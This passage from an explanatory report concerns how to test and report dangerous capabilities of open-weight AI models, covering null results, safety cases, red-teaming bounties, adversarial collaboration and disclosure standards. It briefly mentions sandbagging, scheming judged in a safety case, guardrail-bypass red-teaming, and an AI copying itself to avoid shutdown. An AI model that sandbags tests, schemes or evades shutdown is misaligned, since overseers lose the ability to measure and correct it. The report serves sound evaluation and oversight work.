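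0.30 × 0.40 ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) ≈ 15 per cent

If the team detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, the same null result leaves about a 4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. This figure also depends on how likely the reader thought danger was before the test.

| Probability of danger before the test | After a null result, hit rate 60% | After a null result, hit rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
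| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 38% | 13% |

The hit rate can determine whether a developer should publish. In the earlier example, the developer should publish only if the probability of danger is below 10 per cent. Someone who initially puts that probability at 30 per cent should consider a null result from the better team enough to justify publishing, but not one from the weaker team. Someone who starts at 60 per cent should consider neither team's result enough.

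The hit rate in the formula has to account for both ways of missing a danger. If a team has a 90 per cent chance of finding the right method, and its trial then has 80 per cent power to detect the effect, it will find a real danger only 72 per cent of the time. A null result would then lower the probability of danger from 30 per cent to about 11 per cent, which is too high in this example.

A second null result helps only if the second team could have found what the first one missed. If two teams with hit rates of 60 per cent and unrelated methods both find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 6 per cent. If the second team repeats the first team's methods on the same model, the chance stays near 15 per cent, because the second team will miss the same things. A team with a different background is therefore a better use of the money than a repeat of the test.

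These figures are less exact than they look. If testers found nine of ten planted abilities, uncertainty about their hit rate alone means the final probability could be anywhere from almost zero to 16 per cent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar attempt to weigh Google DeepMind's evidence for one of its models. The reviewers found the exercise valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the resulting numbers directly useful. The calculation is most useful when two people interpret the same null result differently, because they can use it to check whether they disagree about the prior or about how good the testers are.

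### A few quiet years

Supporters can also point out that capable open-weight models have been available for years and nobody has used one to cause a catastrophe. This is evidence of safety, though usually very weak.

Suppose the danger claim, if true, implies one catastrophe every ten years on average. The probability of three years without one would be e^(−0.3), or 74 per cent. If the claim is false and no such catastrophe can happen, the probability is 100 per cent. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 in favour of harmlessness, which lowers a 30 per cent probability of danger to 24 per cent. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take 30 years without a catastrophe.

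The record provides almost no evidence about rarer events. If open-weight models add 0.1 per cent a year to the risk of a pandemic, close to the estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, three years without a pandemic give a likelihood ratio of only 1.003 in favour of no added risk.

Even a ratio of 1.35 is too high for a new model, because the years before its release don't test it. After four months, its own record would give a ratio of only 1.03. Investigators may also fail to notice that an attacker used a model. If they would notice only half the time, three years without a reported case give a ratio of 1.16. People may also be looking for the wrong events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts have not anticipated many of the possible catastrophes.

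The record is more informative if it covers events that the danger claim predicts should happen more often. Suppose the claim predicts one discovered plot a year in which an open-weight model gave important help. Three years without one would give a likelihood ratio of 20 against the claim and lower its probability from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent, provided the police would have discovered such plots and reported the model's role. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the path to a catastrophe into six quantities, from the number of people with the resources and intent to the likely number of deaths. It estimates them partly from past cases and comparable events in other fields. Evidence about some of these quantities appears long before a catastrophe.

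Smaller harms have already been reported. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who described using AI since 2023 to make their operations more effective. The article concludes that such cases have not yet reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. It refers to major AI systems in general, so it is poor evidence about open weights. But it shows that anyone who claims there have been "no incidents so far" needs to say what counts as an incident.

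An incident would not by itself prove the danger claim either. The Combating Terrorism Center recalls the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in October 2001, long before language models could have helped anyone carry out such an attack. Investigators of a new incident would have to show what the model had contributed.

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues imagine that the event has already happened and work out which mistakes could have led to it. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defined a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,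 or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. Setting a threshold in advance makes it much harder for either side to argue afterwards about whether an incident was large enough.

Casper expects the first attack to be caused by either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. A first attack using a well-protected closed model would refute this, even if only the developer's staff could reach the model. But the prediction can be checked only after an attack, so years without one can't count against it. Casper also says that something will eventually happen, which no number of years without an attack can refute, and that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

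Open models tend to trail closed ones by about six months, so he thinks an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. This is his most testable remark in the interview because testers can check it without waiting for an attack.

Years without an attack can count as evidence only if both sides state how likely they think an attack is by a set date. Suppose a critic gives a 60 per cent chance that an attack above Casper's threshold will occur by the end of 2029 with important help from an open-weight model, and a supporter gives 5 per cent. If it happens, the evidence favours the critic by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the supporter by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. The absence of an attack would therefore count against the critic, though less strongly than an attack would count against the supporter.

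Few people will have a firm basis for such figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* obtained estimates by asking 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change if language models reached certain levels of ability. The experts expected it to rise substantially. Their answers are opinions, but they supply the rate needed to judge how much a year without such an epidemic proves.

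### Inability arguments

A developer who wants to use null results to justify publishing M-2 has to build them into an argument. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and railways use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines the version that relies on null results, called an inability argument. This is the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. The developer breaks that claim into specific limits on capability and provides evidence that the model exceeds none of them.

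*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer begins with the easiest ways a model could help an attacker, assuming that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. One example is helping a person without security training find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in the field could. For each, the developer chooses proxy tasks, gives evidence that they resemble the real work, and shows that the model doesn't bring an attacker up to the higher skill level.

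Every step depends on a further claim that could be false, such as that the list of attacks is complete. The template also records "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. For M-2, one defeater is that the testers missed a method. The developer could answer it by reporting how often the team found planted abilities.

To deal with entirely new kinds of attack, the template relies on developers to monitor how people use the system after release, revise the safety case when something new appears, and respond effectively. Developers of open-weight models can do much less of this, so Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight.

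A defensible main claim for M-2 would cover only the attacker and budgets in the protocol, and would state the largest uplift that the test leaves plausible. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a much broader example, that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This scope is right for open weights because it includes altered copies. But no test could support the claim, because enough further training could turn almost any model into a different one. The paper also lists refusal training as an example of the same kind of argument, which is a mistake for an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals.

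An inability argument can also fail even if all its test results are correct. Google DeepMind argued that its closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. It reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one. The outside reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. Showing that a model lacks an ability proves little if an attacker, human or machine, can cause the harm without it.

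### When a null result expires

The reviewers of the Gemini safety case also wanted to know how long it would remain valid. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but some of those abilities are useful in a product, so the company was working to improve them. The reviewers recommended that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in other industries a safety case covers a system's whole life, from early development until the owner takes it out of service. Nobody can take downloaded weights out of service, so someone has to agree to maintain the safety case for as long as people are likely to use the model, even after the developer has moved on to newer ones.

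The two sides can estimate how long a null result will last from the margin by which the model passed:

years until retest = (threshold − upper end of the plausible range) ÷ expected yearly gain from better methods

If better tools and training add 3 points a year (an invented figure), a range of 2 to 11 points for M-2 stays below the threshold of 15 for 16 months. If the upper end is 6 points, the result holds for three years. A range that ends at 14.5 points also passes, but the result holds for only about two months.

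Some events should trigger a retest before that date. The protocol for M-2 could name these:

- A new method raises the score of a comparable model by more than 3 points on similar tasks.
- Someone publishes a version of M-2 with further training in network attacks.
- The cost of preparing an altered copy falls to a tenth of what the testers assumed.
- Investigators find that M-2 gave important help in a real attack.
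- A later exercise with planted abilities shows that the testers' hit rate was much lower than they had believed.

Retesting M-2 after publication can still show companies which attacks to prepare for, give hosting sites a reason to remove the most dangerous altered versions, and correct the baseline for the next release.

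## Who should run the test

A developer about to publish a model benefits if the test finds no danger, because the release can go ahead, while critics of open weights benefit from an alarming demonstration that draws attention to their warnings. Whoever runs the test decides how hard to try, which tasks to use and what to publish, and even honest testers can make these choices in ways that favour the answer they expect.

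### How the record becomes lopsided

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argues that researchers bias their work without fully noticing it when they choose among possible experiments, because they intuitively pick those likely to support their view. A developer who expects a model to be harmless will easily accept simple tools and a short schedule, which produce a weak null result. A critic who expects danger may not see why a comparison group is worth the money. Mindgard, whose business is defending AI systems, got alarming instructions out of Kimi 2.6, but CBS News's account mentioned no check on whether the instructions would work.

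Many developers publish no tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models ran rigorous safety evaluations.

Selective publication distorts the record further. Suppose a model raises beginners' success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, and 20 developers and 20 critics each run a trial with 30 people per group. The standard error is about 11 percentage points, so only about one trial in seven will show a significant increase. If developers publish only null results and critics publish only significant ones, readers will see about 17 null results with an average uplift of 7 points and about three significant results with an average uplift of 27 points.

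The average of all published results would still be about 10 points, the true figure, but only because both sides ran the same number of trials. If the critics had run 100 and the developers 10, the average would be about 20. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many trials each side started, which a public register could list.

### Six arrangements

| Who runs the test | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost |
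|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, including training data and earlier versions | None | High in AI, variable in biology and security | Small beside the cost of training the model |
| Outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement | Whatever the contract allows | Limited if the developer pays or controls publication | High | Moderate, usually for the developer |
| A government institute | Published weights, and earlier copies if the developer agrees | No commercial stake, but possible political pressure | High, with limited staff | Taxpayers' money |
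| An independent non-profit | The same | Depends on its donors and its relations with developers | High, with limited staff | Donors' money |
| A public bounty | Usually the published weights | Entrants are independent, but the sponsor writes the rules | Very mixed | Fixed in advance |
| An adversarial collaboration | Whatever the two sides can obtain | Each side checks the other | Both sides' skills | The most time and negotiation |

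A rival company can be as skilled at testing a model as its developer, without sharing the developer's interest in finding nothing wrong. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, which the paper describes as a possible shortcoming. A rival also has a motive to find fault, so its findings need checking too.

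Outside reviewers can see confidential material, but usually on the developer's terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that the contracts setting these terms are rarely public and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, for example, OpenAI decided which recommendations it had time to follow. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, choose their own measures and work under standard terms, so that developers can't choose an auditor for being lenient. They would let developers correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

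They also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

Government institutes have no product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with filtering the training data. But a government may have other interests in the result. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the same month that the dispute over possible American measures against such models broke out. The timing doesn't show that the assessment was biased, but it is a good reason for a second country's institute to repeat such work. The British and American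 institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 is a step in that direction.

Canary is a non-profit project that combines RAND's experience in policy research with METR's experience in testing what AI systems do on their own. According to RAND's *Canary*, the project will develop ways to evaluate models before release and share the results with other researchers. Most of the named funding comes from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. Donations mean that testers don't depend on developers' fees, but testers still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

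### What a bounty can show

OpenAI opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund on the day it released gpt-oss, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Entrants had to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 600 teams and over 5,900 participants, more people than an institute could employ. The weights were already public, so the contest could not affect the decision to publish them.

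The prizes also influenced what people looked for. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, which nobody had identified before. This encourages variety but gives entrants little reason to confirm each other's findings or measure how often an attack works. MCML's team studied ways around the model's safety guardrails. Another entrant reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the jury praised work on sandbagging, in which a model underperforms when it recognizes a test. Neither entry, as described, measured how much the model would help someone cause harm.

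Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute and ranked entrants by the number of different successful attacks, then by speed. The top five each finished with 924. Such a score is excellent evidence that safeguards fail, but it is little help in estimating how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to break them.

An unclaimed prize is evidence of safety only if capable people tried to win it. A team has a financial reason to enter if

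prize × chance of winning > cost of trying

If a serious attempt costs $50,000 and a team thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, the prize must exceed $500,000 for the team to expect a profit. OpenAI's whole prize fund came to less than $850 per team. A sponsor who wants to cite a null result should offer enough to attract skilled teams and have them register their spending and all their attempts, including failed ones.

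### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. Kahneman introduced the term after years of disputes, including one with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would explain within minutes why it was compatible with her view. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory.

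He called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before the experiment, people struggle to think of the small change to a theory that would accommodate an awkward result, so they provisionally accept the test as fair. Once they know the result, they can reason backward from it and find the change much more easily.

Barbara Mellers refereed Kahneman's later collaboration with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked students about Linda, an outspoken woman with a history of activism. One group estimated how many of 100 such women were bank tellers, and another estimated how many "are bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", or a similar phrase. Feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers, but earlier participants had often given estimates that implied they did. Hertwig thought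 this happened because some people misunderstood "and", and that adding the second "are" would prevent it, but Kahneman disagreed.

In the first experiment, the average estimates were 25 bank tellers and 40 feminist bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed removing an unrelated item from the questionnaire, and the estimates became almost equal, at 21 and 22. Kahneman proposed adding several unrelated items, and the gap returned, at 14 and 23. Neither man conceded, but they had found that the result depended on a feature of the questionnaire they had not been arguing about. Tests of M-2 could easily depend on similar details, such as whether participants can ask each other for help.

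Mellers and colleagues also published a protocol in which each side tells the referee, before the study, which results would change its mind and how it would interpret unwelcome ones. Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another. The referee controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. None said the results favoured their opponent. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, at least under the right conditions, and none thought the work worse than their other research. These figures probably make the method look better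 than it is, because nobody from an abandoned project replied.

### Sceptics and worriers about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

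*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in which sceptics of AI risk and people concerned about it read, debated online and held fortnightly calls together. On the calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

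| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had responded more strongly to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

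One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such demonstrations.

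This is encouraging for joint tests of open-weight models, because a capability test produces the kind of evidence both groups said they would accept. But the participants only predicted how they would react to results, and Kahneman's experience suggests that they may react differently when the results arrive. Even a good crux has a small effect, which is another reason to ask for a concession about M-2 alone rather than a change of mind about open weights. Both groups said seeing their own peers change their minds would be highly informative, so each side should choose representatives its allies trust.

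### A joint protocol

For M-2, the supporter and the critic could divide the work so that each does the part it has most reason to do well.

1. Each side writes its claim, the results that would change its mind and how it would explain an unwelcome one. A referee acceptable to both turns the claims into a matched pair.
2. Both sides agree on the tasks and the baseline. If they dispute an earlier result, they include a repeat of that experiment.
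3. The critic leads elicitation, within the agreed budget. Someone who expects harm will try hard to find it and can't easily complain afterwards that the effort was feeble.
4. The supporter audits the comparison, checking that both groups have equal time, training and motivation and that nobody coaches the people using M-2. Someone who expects no uplift will look hard for anything that exaggerates it.
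5. The referee holds the thresholds and the data, assigns participants at random and has the results marked and analysed by people who don't know who used M-2. The referee's fee is the same whatever the result.
6. After the first result, each side may propose one further experiment, with a deadline.
7. Both sides sign the report. A side that disagrees with part of it adds a dissent of limited length, stating which agreed term it now rejects and why.

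The critic may still neglect the baseline group, and the supporter may try to make it stronger than any real attacker. So the two must agree on the baseline before the critic begins elicitation, and the referee must rule on any later changes.

### Where it is likely to break down

Many disputes will never produce a protocol. Kahneman once proposed a collaboration to two critics, but they refused, and one said that a controversy would be more interesting. A company with a release at stake has stronger reasons to refuse. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people on the edge of a camp when its leaders won't take part, but a developer could then more easily disown the result.

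The two sides may also agree on a test that neither cares about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that searching for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral questions. For M-2, the two sides might settle on a quiz about network security because each expects to keep its position whatever the result. To prevent this, each could say beforehand how the result would affect its position on the release, and the referee could reject a test that would affect neither position.

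Delay is another danger. Kahneman and Treisman took eight years to publish a paper on their experiments, and Kahneman's collaboration with a leading defender of expert intuition took six or seven. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by months, so the referee needs the power to end negotiations and run the test on the terms agreed so far. The referee should also hold a copy of M-2 from the start, so that the developer can't withdraw access if early results look bad.

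### What open weights make easier

A team with the same files, test materials and software can repeat another team's test of M-2 without asking the developer. Before release, the developer can give identical copies to several teams, and after release anyone with suitable hardware can run the test. This makes selective publication riskier both for those who claim the model is harmless and for those who claim it is dangerous, because their opponents can run the experiments they left out. The UK AI Security Institute lists such widespread red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, as an advantage of open weights.

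Independent teams can most easily repeat tests on simulated networks, but will often have to rely on a few specialist institutions for biology tests. Having the weights doesn't give outsiders the hazardous training material or private test questions that a biology test may need, or the laboratory, trained staff and money for a trial like Active Site's.

Testers who deliberately make a model more dangerous may also break the law, or fear that they will. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which legally protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. They want these protections to be narrow, so that nobody can escape liability for harm by calling it research.

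Only the developer can grant access before release. If it refuses, the two sides can still agree on the protocol, deposit it with the referee, and start the test on the day of release. That way, neither side chooses the tasks after seeing what M-2 can do.

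## What to report and what to withhold

After the test of M-2, the two sides have to publish enough for outsiders to judge the result without giving them a guide to repeating the attack. Most of what readers need, such as the number of attempts and who paid for them, is harmless to publish. It is harder to decide how much to say about how the testers altered the model, because those details would save work for an attacker as well as for a second team of testers.

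### Twelve items and the reasons for them

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a model attempts without human participants. STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum requirements. The table lists what a report on an open-weight model should contain and how far STREAM covers each item.

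| Item | Why a reader needs it | Does STREAM ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | Otherwise the testers can fit the claim to the result | Yes, and for the results that would have changed the conclusion |
| Exact model version | The tested copy may differ from the published one | Yes |
| Threat model | Help that matters to a beginner may be useless to an expert | Yes, though the attacker's budget is optional |
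| Alterations, in general terms | Attackers can alter the model too | Yes, if the testers made any |
| Computing and person-hours | A low score after a day's work proves little | Partly, through limits on the model's time and output |
| Methods tried and not tried | The gaps show where another attacker might succeed | The methods tried, and a reason if nobody tried to bypass the safeguards |
| Baseline | A score alone doesn't show what the model adds | Yes |
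| Number of items and attempts | Rare successes need many attempts | Yes |
| Refusals, counted apart from wrong answers | An attacker can remove refusals | Yes, where they affected the result |
| Uncertainty | A small difference may be luck | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest | Testers' choices can favour whoever pays them | Partly, through the affiliations of those who wrote and marked the test |
| Date and conditions for retesting | Attackers' methods improve | Forecasts, but no conditions for retesting |

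The version matters even when a developer tests its own model. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for the released version. Wallace and colleagues note this difference in a footnote and warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable.

Refusals need their own column because there is no single correct way to score them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 200 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses 80. It scores 30 per cent if refusals count as failures and 50 per cent if the tester leaves them out. An uncensored copy that did equally well on the 120 questions the original answered could score anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, depending on how many of the other 80 it got right. Readers can calculate that range from the three counts, but not from either percentage alone.

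McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and best scores to be the most informative in most cases. The best score matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. But the best of 100 runs will usually be higher than the best of five, so the best score means little unless the report also gives the number of runs.

### How three developers' reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three closed models from the spring of 2025. Even counting partly met criteria, no report met much more than half of the applicable criteria on any test. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

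The reports did better together than individually. Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was met in full or in part by at least one report, so developers could fill many of the gaps by copying each other. For example, all three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave the margin of error without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out details of elicitation because these could help attackers or competitors. That can't explain the missing conditions, since a sentence such as "we would have called the model high-risk if it had beaten the experts on two of these tests" wouldn't help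 an attacker.

Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 per cent on the virology test, using an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio later gave both models the test in its standard, harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. OpenAI's result made o3 look no better than o1, probably because the easier format could no longer distinguish between them.

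Applying STREAM involves judgement, and all three of the paper's authors had helped to write it, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the average developer probably did worse. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### What open-weight reports leave out

STREAM assesses how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer who never tried to get past a model's safeguards can earn full marks on that criterion by explaining why. For an open-weight model, that omission can make the other results irrelevant to what an attacker could do. Under STREAM, every report should predict how performance might improve over the next 3 to 6 months, and reports on open-weight models should also cover the next 12 to 24 months.

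Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue in their review *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026) that most existing testing practice suits closed models and fails to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches to address those risks, and compare them with how 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 were evaluated. Only one family fulfilled all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none. Claims that most of these families are harmless therefore rest on weak evidence, although this doesn't show that the other 36 are dangerous.

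*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls testing under malicious fine-tuning "uncommon in practice", citing the review and other work. It adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Without a settled method, readers depend even more on a full account of what the testers tried.

Practice has not obviously improved since the review. For example, Muse Glimmer's model card does not mention malicious fine-tuning. Z.ai has endorsed a stricter framework, and its future reports will be easy to check against it.

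Outside testers can correct a developer's emphasis after release. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI printed Z.ai's claims beside its own results. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at release, but found its overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's, a closed model from December 2025. The two claims are compatible, but readers need CAISI's comparison to see how far the model trailed the frontier.

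Developers who rely on filtered training data should also report how much data they removed and how much computing the filtering took. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit these figures, which makes it hard to find out why some filters work and others don't.

### One model in several configurations

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of how to report versions, dates and refusals, although it concerns a closed model. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Readers can see from these dates that the first findings came from less than a week's work.

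In one of the tests, the AI agent's task is to get genetic sequences past the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. SecureBio reported refusals separately for each configuration of the model.

| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| First version, biological filters off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biological filters off | 100% |
| Three versions with the full public safeguards | 100% |
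| Version with no biological safeguards | 0% |

A single refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" would have hidden the main finding, that the model itself had almost stopped refusing. In the versions with public safeguards, the filters around the model blocked every request, so only a test with the filters off could show the problem. OpenAI fixed it after SecureBio reported it. If the model had been open-weight, the fix would not have protected anyone from an attacker who could remove refusals, and the most important result would have been the last row, where that version scored 69.8 per cent on the task.

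SecureBio also states that its scores on knowledge tests leave out questions the model refused to answer, and therefore don't describe the help the public can get. The first version scored about 61 per cent on both the original Virology Capabilities Test and a newer one that is harder to pass by shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts did little to inflate the original score.

Published refusal rates should also include how often the model answers safe prompts correctly, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on refusals alone. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99 per cent of safe ones correctly.

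### Details that help both sides

Totals, margins of error, numbers of attempts and funding help readers judge a result and give an attacker almost nothing. The cost of altering a model is slightly more sensitive, because a low figure may encourage someone to try. It is still worth publishing, because nobody can decide whether a safeguard is adequate without knowing what it costs to undo. Training data, exact settings, successful prompts and working attack code would be as useful to an attacker as to a second team trying to replicate the result, and both would benefit a great deal.

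OpenAI made roughly this choice with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues outlined their training and stated the attacker's budget, but withheld the altered weights. They argued that such general information would not help attackers enough to outweigh the benefits of openness. This seems right, because the outline lets readers find weaknesses, such as the fact that the rival models were not maliciously fine-tuned, while releasing the altered weights would have given attackers the results of expensive work for free. But the outline doesn't let anyone confirm the scores. A sceptic has to repeat the work with other data or trust the outsiders who took part, such as SecureBio, which helped to run four of the biology tests.

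Testers of open-weight models have a stronger reason to withhold methods than testers of closed ones. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness, and publishing the method then does less harm. A method that works on M-2 today will keep working on every downloaded copy, so waiting a few months doesn't make it safe to publish.

Flaws in other people's software are different because the makers can repair them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If M-2 finds a flaw during a test before release, the testers can use that time to warn the software's maker, then publish the details once most users have installed the repair.

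### Four levels of disclosure

Testers can combine several ways of letting others check a result.

| Arrangement | What it lets others check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General description | Whether the method suits the claim | Nobody can confirm the scores |
| Held-back test items | Whether a model has memorized the published ones | Outsiders can't spot faulty questions |
| Access for vetted reviewers | Almost everything | The public has to trust whoever chose them |
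| Private annex | Whether the testers later changed their account | It proves nothing until somebody reads it |

To detect leaks, SecureBio withholds some questions from all outside organizations and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. It also adds canary strings to its tests, which are unique pieces of text that are easy to search for. It gives developers only overall scores so they can't train a model to pass particular questions.

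Readers still need to see what a test is like. STREAM asks for at least one sample question and answer, and accepts one with the dangerous parts blacked out. Reed and colleagues give the example of a private set of 33 questions in Anthropic's report. The description doesn't make clear whether the questions require a model to recall facts or to plan, so a reader can't tell what a high score would mean.

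STREAM recommends that a developer who leaves sensitive information out of a report show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The reviewers should say what they saw and whether it supports the conclusion. A statement such as "An outside expert reviewed our methods" is too vague to be of much use.

Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Under SecureBio's rules, developers may point out confidential business information before publication, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio discloses whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions and whether a developer paid for the work, and it never lets payment depend on the result.

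For M-2, the referee could hold a private annex with the training data, settings and records of every attempt. The public report could include the annex's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Altering the file would change the code, so reviewers who open the annex two years later could confirm that it is the original. A second team could work from the public outline with the same budget and consult the annex only if its result differed. If the results agreed, the two teams would have confirmed the finding without giving the recipe to anyone else.

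Finding a reviewer may be difficult in the United States. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. Little is public about the programme, and CAISI has assessed some open-weight models separately. But a developer who wants a government review before release may have to look abroad, or use a non-profit instead.

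### Two short reports

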